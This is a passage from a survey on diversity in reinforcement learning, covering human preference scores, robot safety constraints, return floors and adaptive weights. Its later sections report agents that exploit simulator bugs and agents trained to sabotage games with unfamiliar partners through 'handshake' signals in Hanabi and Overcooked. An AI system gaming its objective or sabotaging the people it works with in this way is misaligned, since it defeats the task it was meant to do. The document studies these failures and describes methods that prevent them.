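A person can also judge behaviour while training is under way. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, propose a method called HaSD, which shows someone two short stretches of behaviour and asks which is better. A model learns to predict these choices by giving each stretch a total score R:

> probability of preferring stretch 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

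The agent's reward is the diversity reward from LSD plus α times the learned score. A larger α gives more weight to human preferences, and a negative α would train the agent to do what people dislike.

Hussonnois and colleagues tested this in a circular room with four hazardous areas. After training the skills, they trained a controller to reach random goals by choosing among them, without giving it information about the hazards. The controller reached 98.5% of the goals with HaSD's skills, at an average safety cost of 6.7, and 99.5% with LSD's skills, at an average safety cost of 12.0. Preferences therefore reduced the safety cost by 44% and lowered the success rate by one percentage point.

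That experiment used preferences simulated from a reward function, which are easier to learn from than real people's. In a separate test, Hussonnois and colleagues supplied 1,400 judgements themselves, which took an hour, and got similar but noisier results. With only 40 simulated judgements, HaSD was about as well aligned with the preferences as LSD, which used none.

HaSD adds the human score to the diversity reward, while DoDont and FoG multiply the reward by their scores. The difference matters for exploits because LSD's reward grows with distance. If a glitch throws the robot 50 metres, the reward could outweigh a fixed penalty, but multiplying by zero cancels the reward at any distance. Kim and colleagues tried both approaches to keep a robot out of a hazardous area, and multiplying worked better than every version that added the scores. They acknowledge that careful tuning might close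 the gap.

### Safety constraints on a real robot

Training on a physical robot avoids simulator bugs, but a bad fall can damage the robot. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged Unitree A1 for five hours with URSA, a method that has two safeguards.

The first is a constraint on every skill z:

> C(s, z) ≤ 0, where C is the expected total of future costs, with later costs counting for less

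The user defines a cost that is positive only in unsafe states. C is the total cost, so if safe states have negative costs, a long safe stretch could offset a brief fall.

The other safeguard keeps unsafe states out of URSA's repertoire, the store of observed behaviour from which it draws targets for new skills. Diversity pressure therefore can't turn a fall into a target just because it is unusual. The robot still learned a range of gaits, from crawling with its body near the ground to agile walking.

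The user has to define the safe states by hand, here as an upright posture, so the constraint covers only dangers the user has thought of. A person also had to bring the robot back whenever it left the training area. Real hardware can also have exploitable quirks. Lehman and colleagues describe an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a physical chip to distinguish two signals. It worked perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip. This was another case of reward maximisation, since the algorithm sought one good circuit.

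### When the exploit is the point

An exploit is still a real policy and may be the most distinct one in the set. *Constrained Ensemble Exploration for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2024) lists rolling and somersaults among the "interesting" skills its robots learned, though the FoG researchers treat such movements as a fault. FoG can also encourage odd behaviour. When its developers asked for a humanoid with a twisted posture, 90% of the time people judged its movements more twisted than METRA's. The researchers who found elbow-walking wanted a stock of gaits for a damaged robot, which might well need to walk without its feet, although elbow-walking is useless to someone who wants a normal gait.

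Feldt's aircraft experiment led to proposals to use evolution to find software bugs. *Combining Neuroevolution with the Search for Novelty* (2024) uses novelty search to generate test inputs for games.

In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) look for faults in a trained policy instead of in the environment. They keep the policy fixed and search for starting situations in which it fails. The table shows how many more failures they found than random testing did, with 5,000 tests per run and ten runs per method.

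| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-legged robot on rough ground | 30% more | 56% more |
| Landing a spacecraft | Up to 206% more | Up to 152% more |
| Driving a taxi on a grid | Up to 12% more | 23% fewer |

MAP-Elites beat random testing on all three tasks, while novelty search was less reliable. Mazouni and colleagues attribute the difference to MAP-Elites also favouring situations where the policy earns a low return.

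Even a deliberate search for faults can produce degenerate diversity. On the landing task, MAP-Elites found 189% more kinds of failing behaviour than random testing, measured by where the spacecraft first touched the ground and how fast it was falling. But the failures' final states were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many different places and then hit the same edge of the terrain. An engineer fixing the policy might reasonably count these as one fault.

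## Diversity bought with lost return

Policies that exploit a bug often collect plenty of reward, but diversity training can also produce policies that collect very little and differ from the others mainly because they do the task badly. These failures are easy to notice because the return already measures how well each policy does. It is harder to decide how much return to give up for a new strategy.

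### Why failure is an easy way to differ

There are usually many more ways to do a task badly than to do it well. In the five-by-five grid, an agent makes eight moves, each in one of four directions, and stays in place if it moves into a wall. It has 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences of moves, and only 70 of them (about 1 in 936) reach the far corner.

Successful agents also have fewer ways to differ. After four moves, each has moved only right and down, so it is in one of the five cells on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. A failing agent could be in any of 15 cells.

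### A worked example

Suppose training has found one good policy, and there are three candidates for the second. One candidate is a copy of the first policy with some noise added to its actions.

| Candidate | Return | Diversity | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jittering copy | 98 | 5 | 98 + 5w |
| Real alternative | 90 | 6 | 90 + 6w |
| Useless policy | 0 | 40 | 40w |

With a weighted bonus, no weight w gives the real alternative the highest score. The copy scores highest when w is below 2.8, and the useless policy scores highest when w is above 2.8. The real alternative scores below the copy until w reaches 8, where both score 138 and the useless policy scores 320.

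Tuning the weight on diversity can't fix this. On a graph of return against diversity, a candidate below the straight line from the copy to the useless policy can never have the highest weighted sum. At the real alternative's diversity of 6, that line is at a return of 95.2, and the alternative's return is only 90. If its return were 96, it would win, but only for weights between 2 and about 2.8.

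With a return floor of 85, the search selects the real alternative, because the floor excludes the useless policy and the real alternative has a higher diversity score than the copy. But if the diversity measure counted the jitter and scored the copy at 7, the search would select the copy.

The floor can fail in another way if policies can act at random. A policy that behaves like the copy in 87% of episodes and like the useless policy in the other 13% has an average return of 85, so it meets the floor. If its diversity is also the average of the two, it scores about 9.6, which is higher than the real alternative. Zahavy and colleagues note that the best policies under such constraints are random, but they present this as a reason to train random policies, not as a problem. Kumar and colleagues' method, SMERL, should be less vulnerable because it adds the diversity bonus only in episodes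 with a high enough return.

### What the methods lose in practice

Fu and colleagues report return and diversity for SIPO and four earlier methods. The table shows averages over sets of four policies. PPO is a standard learning algorithm with no diversity reward, and DIPG is Masood and Doshi-Velez's method.

| Method | Humanoid return | Humanoid diversity | Counterattack wins | Corner-kick wins |
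| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 5,299 | not given | 50% | 71% |
| DIPG | 5,191 | 0.12 | 46% | 75% |
| DvD | 4,498 | 0.40 | not run | not run |
| SMERL | 4,253 | 0.01 | 45% | 67% |
| SIPO, Wasserstein | 3,763 | 0.71 | 41% | 56% |
| SIPO, kernel | 3,508 | 0.53 | 70% | 72% |
| RSPO | 1,455 | 0.53 | 76% | 23% |

On the humanoid, RSPO's return was 73% lower than PPO's. The kernel version of SIPO reached the same diversity with a return 34% lower than PPO's, so much of RSPO's loss was unnecessary for that level of diversity. SMERL's return was 20% lower, and its policies were almost identical to one another. DIPG looks like the low-weight case in the worked example. Fu and colleagues set its diversity weight to 0.1 because larger weights made training unstable. At that weight, it kept nearly all of PPO's return but found little diversity.

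The loss varies by task. RSPO won 23% of its corner-kick games, compared with 71% for PPO, but it did better than PPO in the counterattack. On the easy StarCraft map, every method won every game.

Fu and colleagues could not compute the spread of visited states for RSPO in the corner-kick scenario, or for SMERL in either eleven-player scenario, because some of the policies never won an episode.

When a method trains policies one after another, later policies can do worse because the good strategies are already taken. The average humanoid returns of SIPO's four successive policies were:

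| Version | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel | 4,864 | 3,746 | 3,092 | 2,333 |
| Wasserstein | 3,909 | 3,784 | 3,770 | 3,590 |

The kernel version lost about half its return by the fourth policy, while the Wasserstein version lost 8%. The two versions' first policies differed in return by nearly 1,000, which can't come from diversity pressure because a first policy has no earlier ones to differ from. The difference is probably chance, since each figure is an average of only five runs with a large spread. The Wasserstein version's average return was 29% below PPO's, but its first policy was already 26% below, so diversity explains little of the shortfall.

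Returns don't always fall steadily from one policy to the next. With three attackers, seven successive SIPO policies won 92%, 82%, 91%, 64%, 85%, 93% and 65% of their games. The fourth policy's win rate had a standard deviation of 45 percentage points over three runs, as it would if two runs won about 95% of their games and the other won almost none.

Fu and colleagues compared their method with rival methods that they implemented themselves. For football, they ran RSPO with settings from a StarCraft map, which may partly explain the 23%. But two of the team also helped develop RSPO, so they presumably knew how to run it.

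In Zhou and colleagues' own tests, RSPO did much better on the humanoid. Its first five policies had returns of 3,146, 3,148, 3,118, 3,072 and 2,707, so the first four averaged 99% of the initial return. The two papers used different simulators, so the figure of 1,455 may reflect the set-up more than the method. But in Zhou and colleagues' tests on other robots, RSPO's average return fell from the first policy to the fifth, from 2,343 to 1,194 on HalfCheetah and from 1,741 to 841 on a one-legged hopper.

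### Return floors and learned multipliers

Zahavy and colleagues enforce a return floor as follows:

1. Train the first policy on the task reward alone, and treat its return as the best known.
2. Train the next policy to differ from the earlier ones while earning at least a share α of that return.
3. Add it to the set and repeat.

In step 2, the policy receives a mixture of the two rewards:

> reward = σ(λ) · task reward + (1 − σ(λ)) · diversity reward

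The multiplier λ is learned, and σ converts it to a share between 0 and 1. When recent returns are below the floor, λ rises, which shifts weight from diversity to the task reward. Returns above the floor have the opposite effect. *Dual-Force* (2025) describes the same rule, with a separate multiplier for each policy in the set.

Zahavy and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistaken idea that the right multiplier can be found once and then kept fixed. In the worked example, the critical weight is 2.8, at which the copy and the useless policy both score 112. Every random mixture of them also scores 112, including one that fails in half its episodes, so the weighted sum doesn't favor the mixture that meets the floor. Learning the multiplier does favor that mixture, because the multiplier changes whenever the return is on the wrong side of the floor.

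Fu and colleagues also use learned multipliers, to enforce a minimum distance between policies. When they fixed the multiplier at 0.2, training didn't converge in either eleven-player football scenario, and with three attackers all the policies used the same passing route. This supports letting the multiplier change, although they report results for only one fixed value.

There is good evidence that return floors can keep policies competent. With α at 0.9, Zahavy and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand and to walk, and all but one of the policies met the floor. In the standing task, the robot learned to stand on either leg and with its legs spread. In later experiments with DOMiNO, they varied the number of policies on the standing task, and the return for each α stayed about the same. Lowering α allowed more diversity.

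The evidence on diversity is weaker. In the earlier paper, Zahavy and colleagues judged diversity only by looking at the robots' behaviour. Fu and colleagues implemented DOMiNO for their humanoid task and got a diversity score of just 0.01, about the same as SMERL's. They left the result out of their main comparison. The low score may come from a problem with their implementation, but a return floor also permits low diversity.

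Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes a policy can increase the diversity reward only by doing the opposite of what the task rewards. In those cases, a floor on task return produces good policies that aren't diverse. They consider this better than using a fixed weighting of the two rewards, where policies might fluctuate between the two goals and achieve neither.

A similar point applies to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to train chatbots. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) shows that the solution to this training problem has the same form as the solution to the problem of staying as close as possible to the original model while meeting a minimum reward. A model can do well on this objective with a narrow range of high-reward answers.

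### Where to put the floor

The return that a 90% floor requires depends on the first policy and on how the task reward is set up. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) explains that DOMiNO's first policy defines what counts as near-optimal for all the others. For the two first policies from SIPO's humanoid experiments, a 90% floor would have been 4,378 in one case and 3,518 in the other.

The rule also works only when returns are positive. If the best known return is −100, then 90% of it is −90, which no known policy reaches.

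When a task gives a constant reward, useless policies can meet a minimum return. In the humanoid task that Parker-Holder and colleagues used, the robot gets 5 points per time step for staying upright, so it can collect about 5,000 by standing still. Their method, DvD, learned to move forward and reached a median return of 6,091. A minimum set at 90% of that median (5,482) would exclude standing still, but one set at 80% (4,873) would allow it.

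### Weights that adapt

Parker-Holder and colleagues don't use a floor. Their method switches the diversity weight between 0 and 0.5, depending on which has recently been followed by better returns:

1. For each weight, keep an estimate of how likely it is to be followed by an improvement in return, and of how uncertain this likelihood is.
2. Draw a random value from each estimate and use the weight with the higher value.
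3. Check whether the return improved, and update the estimate for that weight.

Suppose returns improved after 7 of 10 rounds with no diversity reward (a weight of 0), but after only 3 of 10 rounds with a weight of 0.5. The method will then mostly use 0, but it will still occasionally try 0.5 in case diversity has become more useful.

NSR-ES, an evolutionary method that combines return with novelty, failed to learn any of four simulated robot tasks that have one good solution or several close together. It often started well, then abandoned successful behaviour for something new. On the same tasks, DvD did almost as well as the same algorithm without a diversity reward, and better on one of them. Fixing DvD's diversity weight at 0.5 gave worse results than adapting it in all five environments where both were tested.

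Parker-Holder and colleagues also proved that a suitable weight exists if the task is finite and has at least as many distinct optimal policies as the set has places. With that weight, the objective is highest only when every policy in the set is optimal and distinct. In the worked example, if the real alternative had a return of 98 like the copy, any weight above 0 and below about 2.9 would select it. But the proof doesn't cover strategies slightly worse than the best, and users often want those.

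Jiang, Piao and colleagues (2024), in *Phasic Diversity Optimization for Population-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that adaptive weights can still harm policies. The method for choosing weights assumes that each weight's chance of helping stays the same, but that chance changes as the agents learn. A bad weight may also harm a policy long after the method stops using that weight.

They tested this in a simulated dogfight, where an aircraft earns points for keeping an opponent in its sights. The best policy had a return of 575 with DvD, compared with 968 for a similar population without a diversity reward. DvD did better in Parker-Holder and colleagues' humanoid experiment, with a return of 6,091 compared with 5,654 for a population without a diversity reward. Each team was testing its own method, so it's hard to say how often adaptive weights reduce return.

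Jiang and colleagues solve this by training for return and diversity separately. One phase improves the policies' returns. The other takes the best policies from an archive and pushes them apart without any task reward. A modified policy can't replace a better one in the archive, so a failed attempt at diversity doesn't destroy a good policy. In the dogfight, this method achieved a best return of 972 and filled an average of 51 of the archive's 100 cells, compared with 33 for DvD.

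The archive does more to maintain the return of the best policies than the return of the set as a whole. In the dogfight, each cell stood for a different way of using the aircraft's controls, and some filled cells held policies that hadn't learned to attack effectively. More training for diversity also tended to lower the return of the worst policy. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar problem with a method based on MAP-Elites. It stored many half-trained policies, which can add a lot to a diversity score even if they perform badly.

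### Multiplying return by diversity

Another way to avoid choosing a weight is to multiply return by diversity. In the worked example, the products are 490 for the copy, 540 for the real alternative and 0 for the useless policy, so the real alternative wins by a small margin. A nearly useless policy with a return of 14 and a diversity of 40 would beat it with 560. The copy would also beat it, with 686, if the diversity measure scored the copy at 7.

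Hamid and colleagues' method, described earlier, multiplies the average reward of several attempts by their diversity. Both factors range from 0 to 1. In their experiments, diversity is the share of attempts that are distinct, or 0 if all attempts are the same. In the grid-world tasks, two attempts are distinct if they visit different sets of rooms.

The product doesn't discourage failure altogether. Suppose a task has only one successful route, every failure is different, and the agent makes four attempts.

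| Successes | Average reward | Diversity | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A set of four successful attempts scores no better than a set of four failed ones, and sets with one or two failures score highest. All the attempts in a set receive the same learning signal, so training also reinforces the failures in a high-scoring set. For a simplified one-step task, Hamid and colleagues proved that training can increase the probability of sets that mix successes and failures. They intend this, because an attempt that fails now may lead to a useful strategy later.

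In practice, the product didn't reduce return much. It solved more problems than ordinary PPO in all five grid-world tasks, including 80% against 46% in a task about walking to a named object. With an exploration bonus, REINFORCE, another standard algorithm, beat the product by less than one percentage point in two of the five. In a creativity task, the product gave slightly fewer valid answers than PPO but more varied ones. None of these experiments isolates the case with only one solution. Applying the score throughout an episode requires restarting the environment from intermediate states, which would be difficult on a physical robot.

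A more direct way to avoid rewarding failure is to measure diversity only where the agent succeeds. *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the return to a diversity score that covers only goal states, so spreading out over other states doesn't raise that score. Return and diversity can still conflict, for instance if later rewards count for less and some goals are further away. This approach also requires a list of goal states, and it can't distinguish two routes to the same goal.

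### For and against a hard floor

The main argument for a hard floor on return is that it prevents a high diversity score from compensating for failure at the task. This matters most when the diversity measure has no upper limit. A floor is also easier to interpret than a weight, because a user can decide to accept a 10% loss of return without knowing what one unit of diversity means.

Zhou and colleagues object that good strategies can have very different returns. In the hard version of their navigation task, four landmarks give 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 times the normal reward, and the highest-reward landmark is the smallest and hardest to find. A floor at 90% of the best return would be 1.17, which excludes two of the four. RSPO has no floor and found all four. No other method they tested learned to reach the highest-reward landmark, so looking for different strategies raised the best return.

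A floor on return can also rule out everything except trivial variation. In Zhou and colleagues' game Escalation, two players each earn a point whenever they step on a light together, and the light then moves to a neighbouring cell. For every number of steps, there is a stable outcome in which both players follow the light that many times and then stop. If the longest possible run is 40 steps, a 90% floor admits only outcomes that last at least 36. These are nearly identical, and the floor excludes the more obviously different outcomes in which the players stop early.

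In the worked example, raising the floor from 85 to 95 also excludes the real alternative and leaves only the copy. A strict floor therefore makes it more important for the diversity measure to ignore jitter and irrelevant features, because the policies can still vary those freely.

SMERL rewards diversity only after the agent's return reaches the floor, and some agents never reach it. Zhou and colleagues report that SMERL kept getting low returns in Escalation and a similar game, so it never started rewarding diversity. All its policies used the same uncooperative strategy, although the best strategies required cooperation. A diversity reward might have helped it find them.

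Fu and colleagues' humanoid results suggest that a strict floor on return could exclude the most diverse set of policies. At 90% of PPO's return, the floor would be 4,769, and only DIPG's set has an average return above that. The diversity score of DIPG's set is 0.12, compared with 0.71 for the most diverse set. Not all the other methods were designed to meet such a floor, so this doesn't prove that diverse policies with high returns are impossible.

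Someone choosing a gait for a real robot may reasonably reject any policy that loses half the return, but someone studying a game may want every stable outcome, including those with low return, and would need a much lower floor on return or none. When the right floor isn't obvious, a user can train sets of policies at several floors and compare which strategies appear as the floor drops.

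## Deliberate failure with the wrong partner

In a cooperative game, a policy can meet a minimum return and still fail on purpose. The minimum usually applies to self-play, where an agent plays with the partner it trained with. Some diversity methods also reward policies for scoring badly in cross-play, where an agent plays with a partner from a separate training run. Agents trained this way often play well with their own partner and sabotage the game with anyone else.

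### Why cross-play is appealing

A convention is a way for a team to play together, such as one chef always fetching onions while the other serves. If two teams can swap members without losing score, as the Overcooked teams with different walking routes can, the differences between their conventions don't matter to the task. This test compares conventions by task reward, so nobody has to choose features or a distance.

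Sarkar and colleagues justify the idea with a bound. Let J(π, π′) be the average score when one player follows π and the other follows π′. Suppose the aim is a set of conventions in which every future partner can find one that suits them. If future partners use a new convention π with probability p, adding it to the set improves the average best score by at least:

> p · ( J(π, π) − the highest J(π, π*) for any convention π* already in the set )

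A convention that scores 10 with itself and 9 with an existing one therefore adds little, while one that scores 10 and 2 could add a lot. The training objective leaves out p, which nobody knows, and puts a weight α on the cross-play term:

> maximise J(π, π) − α · (the highest cross-play score with an earlier convention)

### Blind Bandits

Sarkar and colleagues built a game called Blind Bandits to show what this objective can find. Two players each make k moves, left or right, without seeing the other's moves. They earn a score of S if the first player starts with left and the second player ends with left. They earn G if the first player starts with right, the second player ends with right, and every other move is left. Anything else earns 0.

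With three moves each, there are 64 combinations, of which 16 earn S and only one earns G. Ordinary training starts from random play, where opening left is worth S/2 on average and opening right is worth G/32. Training therefore moves towards S unless G is more than 16 times S.

A bonus for different actions doesn't help much, because the 16 combinations that earn S already differ in moves that have no effect. Sarkar and colleagues trained pairs of conventions with ADAP, the action-based method described earlier, and both conventions almost always earned S. A larger diversity weight only sometimes led to G, and it made training less stable.

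Every convention that earns S also earns S with the first convention, so its total under the cross-play objective with α = 1 is S − S = 0. The convention that earns G earns nothing with the first one, so its total is G. The second convention consistently ended up earning G across ten runs.

### Handshakes

Players in Blind Bandits can't find out who their partner is. In most games they can, so they can get a low cross-play score more easily, by failing on purpose with strangers. Sarkar and colleagues describe an Overcooked chef who starts by putting a plate in an odd place. The chef's usual partner has learned to pick it up. If the plate stays where it is, the chef knows the partner is a stranger and stops cooperating. The signal is called a handshake, and the deliberate failure is called sabotage or self-sabotage.

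Suppose training has found one convention that scores 10, α is 1, and there are three candidates for the second.

| Candidate | Self-play | Cross-play | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of the first convention | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Real alternative | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Copy with a handshake | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 |

The copy with a handshake wins, although it cooks the same way as the first convention. It would also meet a 90% floor on self-play return. The handshake takes only a moment, and the sabotage doesn't lower self-play return because it happens only in states that the agent and its usual partner never reach.

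### Sabotage in Hanabi

Cui and colleagues measured this behaviour in two-player Hanabi. A team scores up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. It loses a life for each card it plays out of order, and losing all three lives ends the game with a score of 0.

They started with four existing agents. Rank Bot tends to give hints about a card's number, Color Bot tends to give hints about its colour, Clone Bot learned from human games, and OBL came from a method called off-belief learning. For each one, they trained new agents to play well with themselves and badly with the existing agent. The simple version of this training used self-play in 75% of games. In the other 25%, it paired the new agent with the existing one and reversed the reward.

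Agents trained this simple way averaged about 23.9 points with themselves and almost exactly 0 with the agents they trained against. Cui and colleagues counted how often these agents played a card already known to be unplayable from the revealed information. The table gives the average number of such plays per game for these agents and for ADVERSITY, the repaired method.

| Partner | Simple training | ADVERSITY |
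| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank Bot | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | 2.17 | 0.05 |
| OBL | 2.04 | 0.09 |
| The agents it didn't train against | 1.57 | 0.05 |

For comparison, OBL makes 0.057 such plays per game when playing with itself, through mistakes and risky bets. The Color Bot figure for simple training is probably too low, because a colour hint often doesn't show that a card is unplayable, and the count leaves out the cards the agent played instead, which it had no hints about.

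The simply trained agents caused 2.67 of the three lives lost per game. Agents trained with ADVERSITY caused 1.42, about half of the three, as one would expect if two players misunderstood each other.

The difference is even clearer in the scores with other partners. One simply trained agent that learned to do badly with Rank Bot also scored only 1.1 with Color Bot, 0.8 with Clone Bot and 0.5 with OBL. The corresponding ADVERSITY agent scored 2.2 with Rank Bot, but 19.8 with Color Bot, 10.0 with Clone Bot and 20.6 with OBL. It used colour hints to point out playable cards, so its low score with Rank Bot came from a real difference in how they play, and it did well with agents that play more like it.

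The saboteurs would have looked better than ADVERSITY's policies to anyone who checked only self-play and cross-play with the target, because the saboteurs scored about 0 with their targets, while ADVERSITY's policies scored from 1.9 to 9.1.

### Hiding the partner's identity

ADVERSITY prevents sabotage by keeping the agent from working out who its partner is. It relies on the fact that Hanabi players can't see their own cards, so the same history of moves fits many possible hands. At each turn in training:

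1. The agent chooses an action based on what it has seen.
2. A random draw selects a partner for this turn, either the existing agent (with probability λ) or a copy of the new agent.
3. A belief model draws a possible state of the game that fits the history. If the partner is the existing agent, the model assumes that the existing agent made all the earlier moves. Otherwise, it assumes that an earlier version of the new agent made them.
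4. The simulator applies the agent's action and the partner's reply to this invented state. The agent learns from the resulting rewards, with their sign reversed if the partner is the existing agent.
5. The real game continues with the agent's chosen action, and training ignores the real reward.

Cui and colleagues call the invented turns fictitious transitions. Suppose λ is 0.25 and playing an unplayable card costs 1 point whoever the partner is. The agent then earns −1 for that move three quarters of the time and +1 the rest of the time, an average of −0.5. It does better with moves that its own partner understands and the existing agent misreads.

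Training produces seven versions of the agent. The first assumes that earlier moves were random, and each later version assumes that they followed the previous version's policy. The weight on the reward for being different, λ, starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.08 per version until it reaches zero. The last versions keep the new conventions without this reward because they inherit the earlier versions' way of interpreting moves.

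ADVERSITY needs a game in which players take turns, see each other's actions and lack some information about the state. It also needs a simulator that can start from an invented state. Sarkar and colleagues point out that it wouldn't work in their version of Overcooked, where both chefs see the whole kitchen, so there is no hidden information to reinterpret. Cui and colleagues say the main limitation is the large amount of computation it requires, which makes large sets of agents hard to train.

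The method also doesn't always find the same convention. Agents from separate runs against Rank Bot scored 24.1 when paired with each other, but those trained against OBL scored only 8.3, perhaps because there are several ways to be incompatible with OBL.

### Switching partners without notice

Sarkar and colleagues' own method, CoMeDi, works when nothing is hidden. The agent may recognise a stranger, but it can't be sure that the stranger will stay. CoMeDi adds episodes of mixed-play to training:

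1. Choose a random time step.
2. Until then, let either the new convention or the most compatible earlier one choose each player's action, at random at every step. Discard these steps.
3. From then on, let the new convention control both players, and reward it for scoring well.

The players get no notice of the switch. A chef who sees the plate left untouched may be about to play with its usual partner, so blocking the kitchen could now cost it reward. The full objective is:

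> maximise J(π, π) − α · J(π, π*) + β · (average score in the mixed-play steps that count)

They tested the weight β in a game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five positions. At each of two time steps, both simultaneously move one or two positions left or right. The players earn 1 point for landing together and lose a fifth of a point for each position between them. If anyone steps off the line, the game ends with a score of −1 for each remaining time step. A perfect total is 2.

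The first convention came from ordinary training and mostly behaved like a hand-written agent that breaks ties by going right. A good second convention would work well with people who go left. The table shows the second convention's results at four values of β.

| β | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Cross-play games with a perfect score | Score with a left-going agent |
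| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1.0 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% | 1.232 |

Without mixed-play, the second convention had the lowest cross-play score, partly because a player stepped off the line in 16% of cross-play games. It also lost nearly 0.4 points in self-play. At β = 0.5, nobody stepped off, self-play was perfect, and the convention did best with the left-going agent. A β of 1.0 was too high, and the second convention made the same moves as the first in 24% of games.

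The right weight is easy to recognise in a game this small. For larger games, Sarkar and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, choosing β so that the mixed-play score is slightly less than half the self-play score. Sabotage may persist even when the score is in that range.

Mixed-play also assumes that repeating a handshake reduces reward. If players can signal without losing reward, they can exchange a new handshake at every step. An agent would then notice the switch to self-play immediately, and could sabotage strangers until the switch. Sarkar and colleagues suggest removing such signals from the environment or penalizing their use.

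### Counting early exits

Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, tested mixed-play in a game where sabotage is also easy to see. Two particles must meet at one of four checkpoints. Loo and colleagues added a boundary that ends the episode if either particle crosses it, so an agent can ruin a game by crossing it immediately. For each method, they trained eight agents and counted how often cross-play episodes ended early.

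| Method | Cross-play episodes that ended early | Average self-play score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIPO (minimises cross-play, no repair) | 59% | 2.1 |
| CoMeDi | 9% | 30.7 |
| XPM-Sim | 1.1% | 21.5 |

CoMeDi's first six agents never ended an episode early, but the seventh did in 17.5% of episodes and the eighth in 57%, a difference the average doesn't show. This may be because few conventions were left to find. With only four checkpoints, a late agent may have no way to get a low cross-play score without sabotage, which then becomes worthwhile despite its drawbacks.

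XPM-Sim, Loo and colleagues' method, uses a model of the environment to start self-play from any state that cross-play reaches. It covers many more of the states in which an agent could misbehave than CoMeDi, which switches to self-play at only one point per episode. But XPM-Sim needs an accurate model. For Overcooked, Loo and colleagues trained a neural network to predict what happens next and used it as the simulator.

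### Playing with people

Sarkar and colleagues also tested whether their conventions helped an agent play with people. With each of three methods, they generated eight conventions and trained one agent to handle all eight. They trained a fourth agent through ordinary self-play. Twenty-five people played two 40-second rounds with each agent in two Overcooked kitchens. The table shows the average scores.

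| Agent | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Cross-play minimisation without mixed-play | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| ADAP (different actions) | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Ordinary self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 |

In Coordination Ring, where the chefs have to avoid bumping into each other, CoMeDi also scored higher than the average of 3.25 that a separate group of eight people reached with an expert human partner. Without mixed-play, minimising cross-play did only slightly better than rewarding different actions.

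This is good evidence that mixed-play produces better partners, but weaker evidence that it produces more diverse ones. In Coordination Ring, the CoMeDi agent served 5.36 dishes on average when paired with itself, compared with 3.47 for the self-play agent and 3.06 for the agent trained without mixed-play. It may have scored higher with people partly because it was better at the game.

Most people also played similarly. A classifier matched what the CoMeDi agent saw during play to the eight conventions. For 20 of the 25 people, the most frequent match was the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play. Three people mostly matched the eighth and two the third. Sarkar and colleagues argue that the other conventions still helped because nobody followed any one convention perfectly.

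### Requiring a best response

Hiding the partner's identity isn't always enough. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a single-move game. One player chooses A or B, the other chooses C, D or E, and both receive the score in the table.

| | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

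The natural pair of conventions is A with C and B with E. Each scores 1 in self-play, and swapping partners gives 0. If the first team plays D instead of C, it loses only 0.1 in self-play, but the cross-play score of B with D falls to −1. D is worse than C whatever the other player does, so the only reason to choose it is to lower the score with an unfamiliar partner.

The players have no earlier move that could serve as a handshake. Suppose the D player meets its own partner, who plays A, 75% of the time, and a stranger, who plays B, 25% of the time, with the reward reversed for the stranger. The player can't tell them apart. Choosing C earns 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0 = 0.75 on average, and choosing D earns 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.925, so the player still prefers D. Hiding the partner's identity prevents sabotage only when the harm to the player's own team outweighs the reward for harming a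 stranger.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore restrict which policies are allowed:

> maximise the diversity objective, subject to: π is a best response to at least one possible partner

A best response to a partner is a policy that scores as high as any policy could with that partner. C is a best response to A, and E is a best response to B. D is never a best response, so the rule excludes it.

It would be impractical to check this condition against every possible partner. Their algorithm, Rational Policy Gradient (RPG), instead gives each agent a training partner called a manipulator:

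1. The agent plays with its manipulator and learns only to maximise the task reward.
2. The algorithm works out how the agent would change after one or more such learning steps.
3. It pairs the changed agents with one another and computes the diversity objective, which is high self-play minus a share of cross-play.
4. It adjusts each manipulator in the direction that would have improved this objective.
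5. The agent takes its real learning step with the manipulator. After training, only the agents are kept.

The agents themselves never receive a reward for harming anyone. A manipulator can make them different only by playing in a way that makes a different response worthwhile.

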